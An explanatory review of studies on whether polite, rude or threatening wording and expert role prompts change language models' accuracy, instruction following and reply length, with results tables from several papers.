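| Tone | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 80.8 / 88.6 | 78.1 / 86.3 | 89.8 / 89.2 | 60.5 / 86.8 |
| Very polite | 81.0 / 88.5 | 80.3 / 86.3 | 90.0 / 88.5 | 72.6 / 86.5 |
| Polite | 81.0 / 88.7 | 81.1 / 86.2 | 89.9 / 89.0 | 73.0 / 87.7 |
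| Neutral | 81.3 / 87.8 | 82.4 / 86.4 | 89.4 / 90.1 | 70.9 / 88.3 |
| Rude | 81.0 / 89.0 | 79.8 / 86.8 | 90.3 / 87.7 | 72.5 / 85.3 |
| Very rude | 81.2 / 88.2 | 78.0 / 87.0 | 90.0 / 87.7 | 67.0 / 86.0 |
| Threatening | 79.3 / 88.7 | 71.2 / 86.9 | 90.7 / 88.6 | 64.2 / 87.0 |
| Gap between best and worst | 2.1 / 1.2 | 11.1 / 0.8 | 1.3 / 2.5 | 12.5 / 3.0 |

The neutral prompt went from best to worst on GPT-4o and from worst to best on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On GPT-5-nano, the gap between the best and worst tones fell from 11 points to less than one. Threats had been by far the worst tone for that model, but were now within a tenth of a point of the best.

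One possible explanation is that reasoning makes a model less sensitive to tone. A model that has to reply with one letter chooses its answer in the first token, so a small effect of tone can decide between two options that are almost equally likely. If the model works through the problem first, one option may become so much more likely than the others that tone no longer changes the answer. However, the openings changed at the same time as the instruction to reason, so the result can't be attributed to either change alone. The settings also changed, because Kumar and Dobariya set the temperature to 0 for every model except GPT-5-nano and turned off the hidden reasoning that Gemini models can do before they reply.

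Separating these causes would require testing the old openings with the new instruction and the new openings with the old one. Reasoning may not be the only cause, because in *Brittlebench* it barely reduced how much changes of wording hurt Claude Opus 4.5's performance.

"Neutral" also changed from the question with nothing added in May to a 20-word sentence in July asking for "the single letter corresponding to the correct option". That request partly conflicts with a system prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o's drop from best to worst may therefore be due to that sentence and have little to do with the absence of emotion.

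The rude opening has a similar problem, because it combined an insult with instructions about how to do the task: it told the model not to "give any extra text" and to answer immediately. In *Does being rude to AI work?*, a blog post from the AI testing company Arize, Bennett (2026) compared polite, neutral and hostile prompts on six models. Rudeness appeared to shorten replies, but much of that effect disappeared once he separated the tone from requests to be brief.

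Hurrying a model might lower its accuracy too. Kumar and Dobariya examined 25 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got right with the neutral opening and wrong with the rude one. On about 20 of them, it chose a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut. On a chemistry question, the model miscounted electrons and stopped there when the prompt was rude, but went back and corrected itself when the prompt was neutral. Yet its replies to rude prompts were longer on average than those to neutral ones, so it didn't simply follow the instruction to be quick.

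Counting only those 25 questions also overstates the harm. Overall accuracy differed between the two tones by 3.0 points, or 17 questions, so the rude opening must have turned about eight wrong answers into right ones.

Between the two studies, accuracy rose under all seven tones for GPT-4o, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With neutral prompts, Flash-Lite gained 17 points and GPT-4o gained 6.5. Because the rise was so general, the instruction to reason is the most likely cause. The rise was also much larger than any effect of tone in the July results. Anyone who wants more accurate answers from a model like these would probably gain more by letting it work through the problem than by changing the tone of the prompt.

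### Six subjects, three companies

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the advantage of rudeness in the 50-question study would hold with more questions and models from different companies. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Scout 1,446 MMLU questions from three sciences (anatomy, astronomy and college biology) and three humanities subjects (US history, philosophy and professional law).

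The researchers borrowed the openings "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?", and compared them with the question alone. Each model answered every version ten times.

They found no advantage for rudeness. Its only significant effects within single subjects were losses, all in the humanities:

| Model | Subject | Accuracy lost with the very rude prompt, compared with neutral (points) | 95% confidence interval |
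|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Philosophy | 3.1 | 0.8 to 5.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Philosophy | 3.2 | 0.9 to 5.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Professional law | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.8 |

Tone had no significant effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy in any subject. Politeness didn't reliably improve accuracy. On philosophy questions, GPT-4o mini scored 2.1 points lower with the very polite prompt than with the neutral one.

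Each of these results is weak on its own. Across three models, six subjects and three pairs of tones, four of the 54 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about three.

The direction of the differences is more persuasive. Of the 36 comparisons that involved the very rude prompt, the milder wording was more accurate in 27, the rude one was more accurate in five, and four were ties. The comparisons aren't independent, because each set of rude answers appears in two of them, but the pattern suggests that rudeness slightly reduces accuracy.

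The study's firmest result comes from pooling subjects. Across the three humanities, rudeness lowered Llama 4 Scout's score by 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.1), or about 20 of 1,015 questions. GPT-4o mini showed no significant effect in the pooled humanities, but it did in the pooled sciences, where it scored 1.4 points higher with very polite prompts than with very rude ones.

Cai and colleagues suggest that tone matters more in subjects that call for interpretation. The pooled result for GPT-4o mini doesn't fit that idea well, and the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the May 2026 study don't either, since physics and mathematics were among the subjects most sensitive to tone.

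### How far the evidence reaches models from 2026

The newest models with detailed results on tone and question answering were released in 2025, and most of them are smaller, cheaper ones. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) collected 22,500 replies in English, Hindi and Spanish, but its five models included older ones such as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3. It also rated qualities such as clarity and depth, not whether the answers were correct. Polite prompts raised average quality by up to 11%, but the best style was courteous or direct in English, deferential in Hindi and assertive in Spanish.

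The most informative test on newer models uses a different task: judging how relevant a passage of text is to a search query. Search companies use language models for this. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) had eight models, most of them from 2026, score passages from 0 to 3. The full set contained 3,498 query-passage pairs, and the three most expensive models judged 40% of it.

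The prompts had five levels of politeness, with three wordings at each level. The rudest included "Don't waste my time with explanations", and the politest began "I would be incredibly grateful if you could kindly evaluate". Zhang and Li used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely the scores matched those of human judges. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete.

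| Model | Agreement with neutral prompts | Change with the rudest prompts | Change with the politest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.430 | +0.054 | +0.053 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.327 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.434 | −0.001 | −0.010 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.486 | −0.008 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.441 | +0.013 | −0.047 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.374 | +0.001 | −0.008 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.497 | +0.011 | −0.012 |
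| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.445 | −0.023 | −0.006 |

Most of the changes were tiny. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash showed a clear pattern, and it agreed more with people when the prompt was very rude or very polite.

Zhang and Li think that tone changes how strict a model is, not how well it judges. Suppose a model's average score with neutral prompts is Δ above the human average, and a change of tone shifts the model's average by D. The distance between the two averages then changes by |Δ + D| − |Δ|. DeepSeek V4 Flash was lenient, scoring 0.543 above the human average. If a rude prompt lowered its average by 0.1, the distance would shrink to 0.443 and agreement would probably rise. If a model were already 0.05 stricter than people, the same shift would widen the distance to 0.15 and agreement would probably fall.

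The data fit this account fairly well. Across the seven non-reasoning models, agreement tended to be higher when the distance was smaller, with a rank correlation of −0.68 (p = 0.019). Zhang and Li measured the two quantities on separate sets of queries, so the correlation doesn't come from reusing the same scores.

They suggest that their account could also explain why rudeness helped in some studies and hurt in others. That is less convincing, because a multiple-choice question has no scale on which a model can be lenient or strict. Something else would have to explain why GPT-5-nano scored 11 points lower when threatened.

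The drop of 0.047 for Gemini 3.5 Flash came from only one of the three very polite wordings, which lowered the model's agreement with people from 0.45 to 0.27. An automatic politeness classifier had scored all three almost the same, so the effect of a single phrase can easily be mistaken for an effect of tone. Most of the question-answering studies used only one to three wordings per tone, so they can't rule out that an odd phrase, rather than its politeness, produced some of their differences.

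## Does telling a model that it is an expert improve its work?

Telling a model "you are an experienced cardiologist" may help by indicating which facts, standards and vocabulary the user wants. A patient leaflet and a hospital guideline, for example, would cover chest pain differently. The role doesn't add to the model's medical knowledge, because the weights stay the same. In experiments, expert roles have often added detail to open-ended replies but have rarely improved accuracy on questions with one right answer. They can also make a model worse at following the user's other instructions.

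### What developers advise

Setting a role in the system prompt "focuses Claude's behavior and tone", according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. Its example gives Claude Opus 5.5 the role of a coding assistant specialising in Python. In an older guide, still online in November 2025, Anthropic also promised "enhanced accuracy" in complex work such as legal analysis.

OpenAI's *Prompting* recommends putting tone or role guidance in the system message. Role definitions had gone out of fashion, but they returned to the top of the company's suggested prompt structure with GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*. In its notes on that model, OpenAI adds that customer-facing products may need explicit guidance on personality and warmth. Most of this advice is about how a reply should sound, and a role can change that without making the answer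 more accurate.

### The early experiments disagreed

The best-known evidence that role prompts help comes from Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*. They gave GPT-3.5 twelve sets of reasoning problems. For the maths problems, they first told the model that it was an excellent maths teacher and that the user was one of its students. They sampled several replies, picked the one that best fitted the role, and put the message and that reply before every question.

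With a role prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose on ten of the twelve sets. It went from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a puzzle about joining the last letters of several words. The three largest gains came on the three sets where GPT-3.5 didn't normally write out its reasoning. Kong and colleagues conclude that the role indirectly prompts the model to reason step by step. The role prompt for the letter puzzle also described the task a second time, which may have helped.

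They then tried other roles on AQuA and on SVAMP, a set of simpler arithmetic problems:

| Role given to GPT-3.5 | AQuA (%) | SVAMP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 75.3 |
| Maths teacher | 63.8 | 83.8 |
| Mathematician | 60.2 | 82.3 |
| Police officer | 59.8 | 82.3 |
| Farmer | 59.8 | 82.2 |
| Doctor | 56.3 | 74.4 |
| Writer | 55.5 | 82.0 |
| Careless student | 51.6 | 68.7 |
| Maths beginner | 45.3 | 72.9 |

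AQuA has 254 test questions, so the model answered only one more correctly as a mathematician than as a police officer or a farmer. Most of the gain therefore can't come from mathematical expertise. The opening exchange, in which the model promises to help, probably produced much of it. When Kong and colleagues used only the sentence "you are a math teacher" and asked for an answer, accuracy on AQuA was 57.1%, or nine more correct answers than with no role.

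The largest negative result is from Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, which they later extended to models from 2024. They put 162 roles, 112 of them occupations and the rest relationships such as "mother" or "friend", in front of 2,410 MMLU questions. They tested open-weight models from the Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. No role significantly improved accuracy compared with having no role, and some reduced it. None of the 162 roles had a significant effect on Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-72B.

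Giving a model a role that matched the question's subject, such as a lawyer for a law question, made its answers on average only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than giving it a role from another field.

Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy would rise considerably if one could pick the best role for each question, but with 162 roles to choose from, chance alone could produce a large gain. Suppose a model gets a question wrong without a role, and each role has an independent 2% chance of making it answer correctly. The chance that at least one role succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁶², or about 96%. The automatic methods they tried for choosing a role did little better than picking one at random, and on Qwen2.5-72B they did worse.

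### A recent claim of large gains

In October 2026, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues reported much better results for roles in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They combined a role with a request for step-by-step reasoning and tested 20 models on seven benchmarks. The combination beat both baselines, the plain question and the question with "Let's think step by step", in about two-thirds of cases. The largest gain was 44 points.

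The comparison favours role prompts, because Khan and colleagues report only the best role and wording for each model and benchmark. For the 15 open-weight models, they tried two roles from a fixed list, each in three positions, and compared these six prompts with two baselines. If only chance separated the eight scores, a role prompt would come first 75% of the time, so coming first two-thirds of the time is no evidence that roles help.

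A scoring error is another likely explanation for the 44-point gain. On AQuA, Gemma 3 12B scored 23% with the step-by-step request alone and 67% with the role. Guessing among AQuA's five options would give 20%, and other models of similar size scored about 60% to 70% without a role. The scoring program looked for the first letter or number that could be an answer, so it may have misread Gemma's baseline replies. The same model did worse with a role on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, where it scored 85% with the plain question and 51% with a role.

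Changing "expert" to "amateur" in the prompt lowered the score in all 18 combinations of six models and three benchmarks. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the "expert" prompts were ones that had already scored well. Still, the result fits the low scores in 2023 when models were told to act as a careless student or a maths beginner. A model can follow an instruction to do badly, but calling it an expert can't give it knowledge it lacks.

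### Helpful experts and harmful names

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) set three requirements for role prompts. An expert role shouldn't lower accuracy, an irrelevant detail in the role shouldn't change it, and a more relevant or better educated persona should do at least as well as a less qualified one. They tested nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion weights, on 27 tasks containing 21,575 questions.

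The first requirement held on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert, meaning that accuracy rose or did not change significantly. The best results came from roles that Gemma-2-27B wrote for each question at three levels of detail. For a question about ancient Crete, these might be an expert in history, ancient history, or Minoan civilisation. With the middle level, Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of the tasks and got significantly worse on none. The narrowest roles lowered Gemma-2-27B's own accuracy on 22% of the tasks and raised it on 11%.

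A narrow role can hint at the kind of mathematics a problem needs. One example was an expert in "properties of the ceiling function". Across all models, focused and narrow roles brought significant gains on average, while fixed roles such as "expert in math" did not. Each step towards a narrower speciality added only about 0.8 points.

Models did worse on the second requirement. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Your name is Gustavo" and "Your favorite color is green", using twelve names and six colours. Some of these details lowered accuracy by almost 30 points. Depending on the model, the worst name or colour had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of the tasks.

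Taking the worst of twelve names makes it more likely that one will seem harmful by chance. If each name had a 2.5% chance of producing a false drop in accuracy, independently of the others, at least one would produce a false drop on 26% of tasks. But names and colours also lowered accuracy on average over all models and tasks, so selecting the worst name doesn't explain all of the harm.

On the third requirement, the largest Llama and Gemma models often did better when given personas with more education, but the smaller ones and all the Qwen models mostly showed no clear pattern. In many tasks, models scored about the same whether the persona was an expert in the task's field, a related field or an unrelated one.

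### Recall, style and refusals

Expert roles may help with some kinds of work and harm others. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, argue that roles interfere with recalling facts from pretraining but strengthen habits from later training, such as keeping to a format, matching a tone and refusing dangerous requests. Based on the scores, they suggest that a role puts the model into an instruction-following mode that gets in the way of recall.

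The tests covered MMLU, three sets of harmful requests, and MT-Bench, a set of writing, reasoning and other tasks for which a second model scores the answers out of 10. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the model's default prompt and the second is for an expert role matched to the task.

| Model | MT-Bench score | MMLU accuracy (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
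| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.56 / 7.53 | 71.7 / 69.0 | 60.3 / 67.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.74 / 7.16 | 59.8 / 58.4 | 85.5 / 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.23 / 7.46 | 68.4 / 46.3 | 52.9 / 62.0 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 6.51 / 6.73 | 53.1 / 50.5 | 0.0 / 0.1 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 6.78 / 6.73 | 52.6 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

With an expert role, MMLU accuracy fell in all five models. Longer role descriptions lowered accuracy more. In another comparison, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a minimal one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a role it correctly answered 35/36, but when told it was a maths expert it miscounted the outcomes.

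But lost knowledge can't explain all of the drop. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. The model may have stopped giving its answers in the required format.

The refusal results support the other half of the argument, at least for the three models that refused anything to begin with. The role in that test was "safety monitor", which is close to an instruction to refuse. The supposed gains in style and format are much less consistent. Mistral-7B got worse in all eight MT-Bench categories, including writing and role-play. Each category has only ten questions, so the result for any single category is uncertain. Hu and colleagues list coding among the skills that roles damage, but Qwen2.5-7B's coding score fell from 7.40 to 6.75, a smaller change than the stated margin of ±1.0 on the second score.

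All these models are small, with 7 or 8 billion weights. The two R1 models, trained on another model's written reasoning, also improved on reasoning, coding and science tasks whichever role they were given. Because these gains didn't depend on the role, they aren't evidence that expertise helped.

### More depth, less clarity

Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what people use roles for. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions about medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each reply from 1 to 5 on six qualities without being shown which prompt had produced it.

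The average score barely changed, from 4.39 without a role to 4.38 with one. Two other models had helped to select the role from a list of 38. Expert depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92, but clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy fell slightly, from 4.05 to 4.01. The role also made replies longer, with more caveats and technical terms.

This helped with some kinds of question but not others. On requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain on climbing stairs, the selected role raised the average score slightly, from 4.38 to 4.40. On requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, it lowered the average from 4.44 to 4.32. An expert's caution may help a worried patient, but it makes it harder to explain something simply. The differences are small and come from one older model and one judge.

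### The same request with and without a role

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test on newer models, reported in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for cases where a user had assigned a role and then asked for real work. They wrote each request with and without the role, and added the same one to three formal rules to both versions, such as a word limit, a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase.

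Each of eight models answered about 1,340 pairs of requests. A separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B then played the user and continued each conversation for up to five exchanges. A program checked whether replies obeyed the rules, and the same Qwen model scored the other qualities from 1 to 5.

| Model | All rules obeyed, without / with role (%) | Expert depth, without / with role | Change in completeness of the work |
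|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9 / 52.4 | 2.56 / 3.55 | +0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3 / 53.4 | 2.84 / 3.76 | +0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3 / 53.2 | 2.93 / 3.91 | +0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5 / 55.6 | 3.24 / 4.20 | +0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4 / 58.3 | 3.45 / 3.83 | +0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9 / 58.0 | 3.26 / 3.25 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4 / 60.1 | 3.28 / 3.80 | +0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0 / 58.9 | 1.99 / 2.04 | +0.19 |

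Every model followed the rules less often with a role, by between 17 and 30 percentage points. Depth improved in only some models. The Qwen models gained almost a full point on the five-point scale, which Ji and colleagues report as nearly 20 points out of 100. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no significant gain. Claude's work was also slightly less complete with a role, and it did not improve significantly on any quality that the study compared with and without one.

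The study's opening example asks for a brief guideline for emergency doctors on treating adults with acute heart failure. The reply must contain no commas, and its title must be in double angle brackets. Without a role, the model follows both rules but gives generic advice, such as monitoring kidney function. When given the role of a cardiologist, it gives more specialist detail, including signs of poor blood flow, and its expertise score reaches the maximum of 5.0. But it breaks the title rule by using an ordinary heading, and it adds a reference that Ji and colleagues mark as fabricated. Its reliability score drops from 5.0 to 3.4.

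Another pair of replies suggests that roles interfere with rules by leading the model to add text that can break them. A user wanted a search pattern for finding mentions of a "13th-month salary" in German text, again without commas. With no role, the model returned only the pattern. As an "analyst", it added an introduction and an explanation. It also noted correctly that the pattern contained no commas, as requested, but the sentences around the pattern contained four.

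Length doesn't explain the drop, even though longer replies have more room for mistakes. The estimated effect of the role hardly changed when Ji and colleagues took length into account. The drop was largest for rules about the body of the text, such as required words and length limits, and smaller for rules about titles and section labels.

This is strong evidence that the role prompts led to more broken rules, since a program checked for them and all eight models showed the same pattern. The evidence that expertise was the cause is weaker. Ji and colleagues only compared prompts with a role to prompts without one, so they can't tell whether a non-expert role or an unrelated phrase would have had a similar effect.

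### What the judge could measure

For each quality, the judge answered a checklist of three to seven yes-or-no questions, written from the version of the request without the role. It converted the share of items passed into a score from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The rise of 0.96 for Qwen3.5-397B means its replies passed about 24 percentage points more of the expert-depth items.

A judge of this kind can detect fairly well whether a reply discusses trade-offs or includes every part of a plan. Three people scored 100 pairs of replies with the same checklists, and they agreed with the judge about as often as with one another. Their scores for depth had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with the judge's.

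The size of the gain is less certain. When four models judged the same 200 pairs of Qwen replies, the gain in depth was 0.35 with the original judge but only 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8. The gain was also smaller among pairs of Qwen replies that were about equally long, at 0.46 compared with 0.97 over all the pairs.

The judge couldn't look anything up, so it couldn't establish whether a reply was true. It scored fabrication by checking whether names, figures and citations had support in the conversation, so a reply could fail for citing a real study that the user hadn't mentioned, or pass despite making a false general statement. On that test the average changes were small, from −0.12 to +0.05, and GPT-5.4 improved slightly. The judges disagreed about correctness on the 200 pairs. Qwen and Gemini rated replies slightly more correct when the model was given a role, while GPT-5.4 and Claude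 rated them less correct.

Some gains in depth may also come from fewer refusals. One user asked for a detailed medical case study of a named woman, with references to images. Without a role, the model refused and scored 1.0 for depth. Given the role of "medical researcher", it wrote the case study and scored 5.0, but it made up scan results, a journal article and a hospital doctor's signature. The role made the model more likely to write something that looked like a medical document, but probably didn't improve its medical knowledge.

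### When users say who they are

A user who writes "I am a doctor" is describing the reader, so the reply may need different wording and detail, but it should be as accurate as it would be for anyone else.

There is little direct evidence on whether telling a model your own job improves its answers. Half of the prompts that Zheng and colleagues tested described the audience, as in "You are talking to a fireman", and the other half gave the role to the model. Answers to the audience prompts were slightly more accurate, and the difference was statistically significant. This doesn't show that stating one's own job helps, since the comparison was with giving the model that role. The audience descriptions also came from the prompt's author rather than from users describing themselves, and the questions were multiple-choice, so the model couldn't adapt its answers to the reader.

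Kong and colleagues also cast the user as a student in one of their AQuA prompts, and accuracy rose from 57.1% to 60.2%, or by eight questions. But that prompt also described the teacher as "excellent" and always correct, so the student role may not have contributed to the gain.

### When a role is more than a label

Putting "you are an expert in law" before a multiple-choice question about contracts adds almost no information, because the question already shows the subject and the answer options show what form the reply should take. This may be why the broad labels improved accuracy so little in the tests by Zheng, Luz de Araujo and their colleagues.

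A role adds more information when the request is ambiguous. "Review this business plan" could call for an investor's view of the risks or an engineer's view of whether the product will work, and naming a role makes clear which is wanted. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a user asked for code to detect and prevent sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain and spinal injuries. The plain request produced a generic plan for a prediction program. With the words "as a data scientist" added, the reply addressed the shortage of sepsis cases in the data and warned that the large amounts of fluid normally given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

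Ji and colleagues removed requests that made sense only with the role, because they could not be fairly compared with a version that lacked it. Their results may therefore leave out some of the cases where a role is most useful.

A user can often state the missing information directly. For example, asking for the main financial risks and the evidence behind each one specifies the task more fully than "act as an investor" does. None of these studies compared a role with an instruction that stated the same requirements, so they don't show whether a role has any effect beyond the information it conveys.

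## What changes when accuracy does not?

A frame can make replies longer, and therefore more expensive, while leaving the number of correct answers almost unchanged. Studies find differences in length more often than in accuracy, but they disagree about whether politeness makes replies longer or shorter.

### Reply length across seven tones

Kumar and Dobariya designed their July 2026 study mainly to measure reply length. They counted the output tokens in each reply to their 570 MMLU questions. The table shows the average number of tokens per reply over ten runs and whether the opening asked for a short or quick answer.

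| Tone | Asked for a short or quick answer | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | No | 291 | 1,373 | 928 | 1,943 |
| Very polite | No | 286 | 1,379 | 895 | 1,979 |
| Polite | No | 277 | 1,366 | 939 | 2,195 |
| Neutral | Yes | 270 | 1,216 | 800 | 1,222 |
| Rude | Yes | 223 | 1,199 | 725 | 1,652 |
| Very rude | Yes | 261 | 1,278 | 798 | 1,822 |
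| Threatening | Yes | 261 | 1,234 | 942 | 1,605 |
| Gap, as a share of the longest | | 23.2% | 13.1% | 23.0% | 44.3% |
| Gap, as a share of the shortest | | 30.2% | 15.0% | 29.9% | 79.7% |

Accuracy in the same test differed by at most 3 points between tones. Switching Flash-Lite from the polite opening, which produced the longest replies, to the neutral one cut the average reply by 44.3%, from 2,195 tokens to 1,222. Switching the other way made replies 80% longer. In the Fortune article *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported the 44.3% as an effect on "computing costs". The effect on a whole bill would be somewhat smaller, since customers also pay for the tokens they send.

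GPT-4o gave shorter answers with the rude opening than with any other tone, and chance can't explain the difference. Its ten runs with the rude opening averaged between 218 and 235 output tokens per answer, and no run with any other tone averaged below 255. GPT-4o produced 399 correct answers per 100,000 output tokens with the rude opening and 305 with the sycophantic one.

The Flash-Lite averages are harder to interpret, because a few very long replies could move them. On a physics question about a cannon mounted on a truck, the model wrote 10,358 tokens with the neutral opening and 435 with the rude one. About 25 differences of that size, but with the rude reply longer, would account for the whole gap between its rude and neutral averages. The model's ten runs were identical, so averaging across them does not reduce the effect of such replies.

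### Rudeness or a request to be brief?

The openings differed in more than tone. Only four of the seven partly contradicted the system prompt's request for step-by-step reasoning: the neutral one asked for a single letter, the rude one banned extra text, the very rude one ruled out "useless commentary", and the threat demanded an instant answer.

In three of the four models, every opening that asked for a short or quick answer got shorter replies than every opening that didn't. In the fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the threat was the only exception. The neutral opening is the most useful case because it contains no hostility and still produced short replies. The polite opening may have lengthened replies because it asked the model to evaluate the question "carefully", not because it was courteous.

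Requests for brevity don't fully explain the differences in reply length. Flash-Lite's replies were 35% longer with the rude opening than with the neutral one, although both asked for brevity. The neutral opening's "the single letter" may be a clearer instruction than the rude opening's "don't waste my time".

To separate the effect of hostility from the effect of asking for a short answer, a test would need polite, neutral and hostile wordings, each with and without the same request for brevity. If the hostile and neutral wordings got equally long replies without that request, hostility alone would not be saving anything. In Bennett's October 2026 test, separating the two removed much, but not all, of the apparent saving from rudeness. That result is only a lead, because it comes from a company that sells AI testing tools.

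### Real requests, with and without courtesy

A larger experiment, reported in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath, 2025), changed little besides the politeness of the prompts. The researchers took English requests that real people had sent to ChatGPT and had GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model, rewrite each one in the opposite tone. For example, "Can you please find me a stevia-free chocolate protein powder?" became "Find me a stevia-free chocolate protein powder." They kept 15,961 pairs that differed by no more than five tokens and sent both versions to GPT-4-Turbo.

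Here, polite requests got shorter replies, averaging 483 tokens compared with 496 for other requests, a difference of 12 tokens, or 2.5%. Alavi and colleagues report a 14-token difference after adjusting for request length (95% confidence interval about 8 to 21). The unadjusted figure is closer to what a user would see, because adding "please" lengthens a request.

This doesn't directly contradict the July 2026 results, because the "non-polite" requests were mostly plain commands, not insults, and didn't ask for a single-letter answer. But the experiment has its own confound. Only 21% of the original requests were polite, so a model wrote most of the polite versions while people wrote most of the non-polite ones. In 100 excluded pairs that the researchers checked, the rewriting had often corrected grammar as well. Smaller corrections may remain in the pairs they kept, and tidier requests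 might get shorter replies.

The saving didn't seem to reduce quality. In a separate test, 401 people each rated one reply on a seven-point scale. Replies to polite requests averaged 5.26 and replies to the others averaged 5.37, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test covered only 20 pairs of requests and left out technical subjects, so it could have missed a small loss of quality or one confined to harder tasks.

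The money involved is tiny for one user and large only across all users. Alavi and colleagues assume a price of $12 per million output tokens, so 14 tokens cost $0.000168, and a company that sent a million requests a month would save $168 by making them all polite. The researchers multiply the same amount by 2.2 billion requests a day to estimate up to $11 million a month in extra revenue for OpenAI. That estimate compares all requests being blunt with all being polite, and it assumes that the 14-token difference found with GPT-4-Turbo applies to every request.

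The type of task affects reply length far more than tone does. Requests to write a text got replies about 190 tokens longer than classification tasks did. Asking for a particular length also seems to work better than adjusting the tone. The researchers asked "What is earthing?" five times, requesting 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 tokens, and got 118, 152, 211, 237 and 306. Four of the five replies came within 6% of the target. The researchers still present this as evidence that models can't control their length reliably, which is true for someone who needs an exact bill.

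### Polite, curious and hostile cooks

Tone has more chances to affect a model's answers in a conversation than in a single question. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) began with 30 typed conversations in which people followed a recipe with help from an assistant secretly played by a human. The researchers sorted the users into four styles. The largest group, 16 people, was "hyper-efficient" and mostly typed things like "next". Seven were polite and engaged, six asked many questions, and one was so polite that they were put in a separate group. The researchers also invented a fifth style for users who insult the assistant and criticise its answers.

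They then simulated 18,000 conversations across six recipes, with one language model playing the user and one of three small open-weight models playing the assistant. Each cell of the table gives the average number of words the assistant wrote per recipe step, followed by the number of separate facts in those words.

| User's style | DeepSeek 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpolite | 69.9 / 2.03 | 67.9 / 2.11 | 53.0 / 1.93 |
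| Polite and engaged | 50.2 / 1.87 | 53.2 / 2.03 | 38.3 / 1.68 |
| Engagement-seeking | 76.9 / 2.16 | 69.8 / 2.26 | 57.5 / 2.02 |
| Hyper-efficient | 42.6 / 1.59 | 42.8 / 1.87 | 30.3 / 1.46 |
| Impolite | 66.2 / 1.73 | 63.2 / 2.11 | 44.4 / 1.63 |

Users who sought engagement got 63% to 89% more words than hyper-efficient ones, but only 21% to 38% more facts. Most of that difference probably isn't due to politeness, because the styles also differ in how many questions the user asks. Someone who asks two questions about a step will get more text than someone who types "next".

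The comparison between polite and impolite users is better evidence about tone. Impolite users got 16% to 32% more words than polite and engaged ones, with about the same number of facts. Like the GPT-4-Turbo experiment, this shows that courtesy can go with shorter replies. But insults aren't the only possible reason for the longer replies. The impolite users also complained that answers were irrelevant, and an assistant may respond to a complaint by explaining again.

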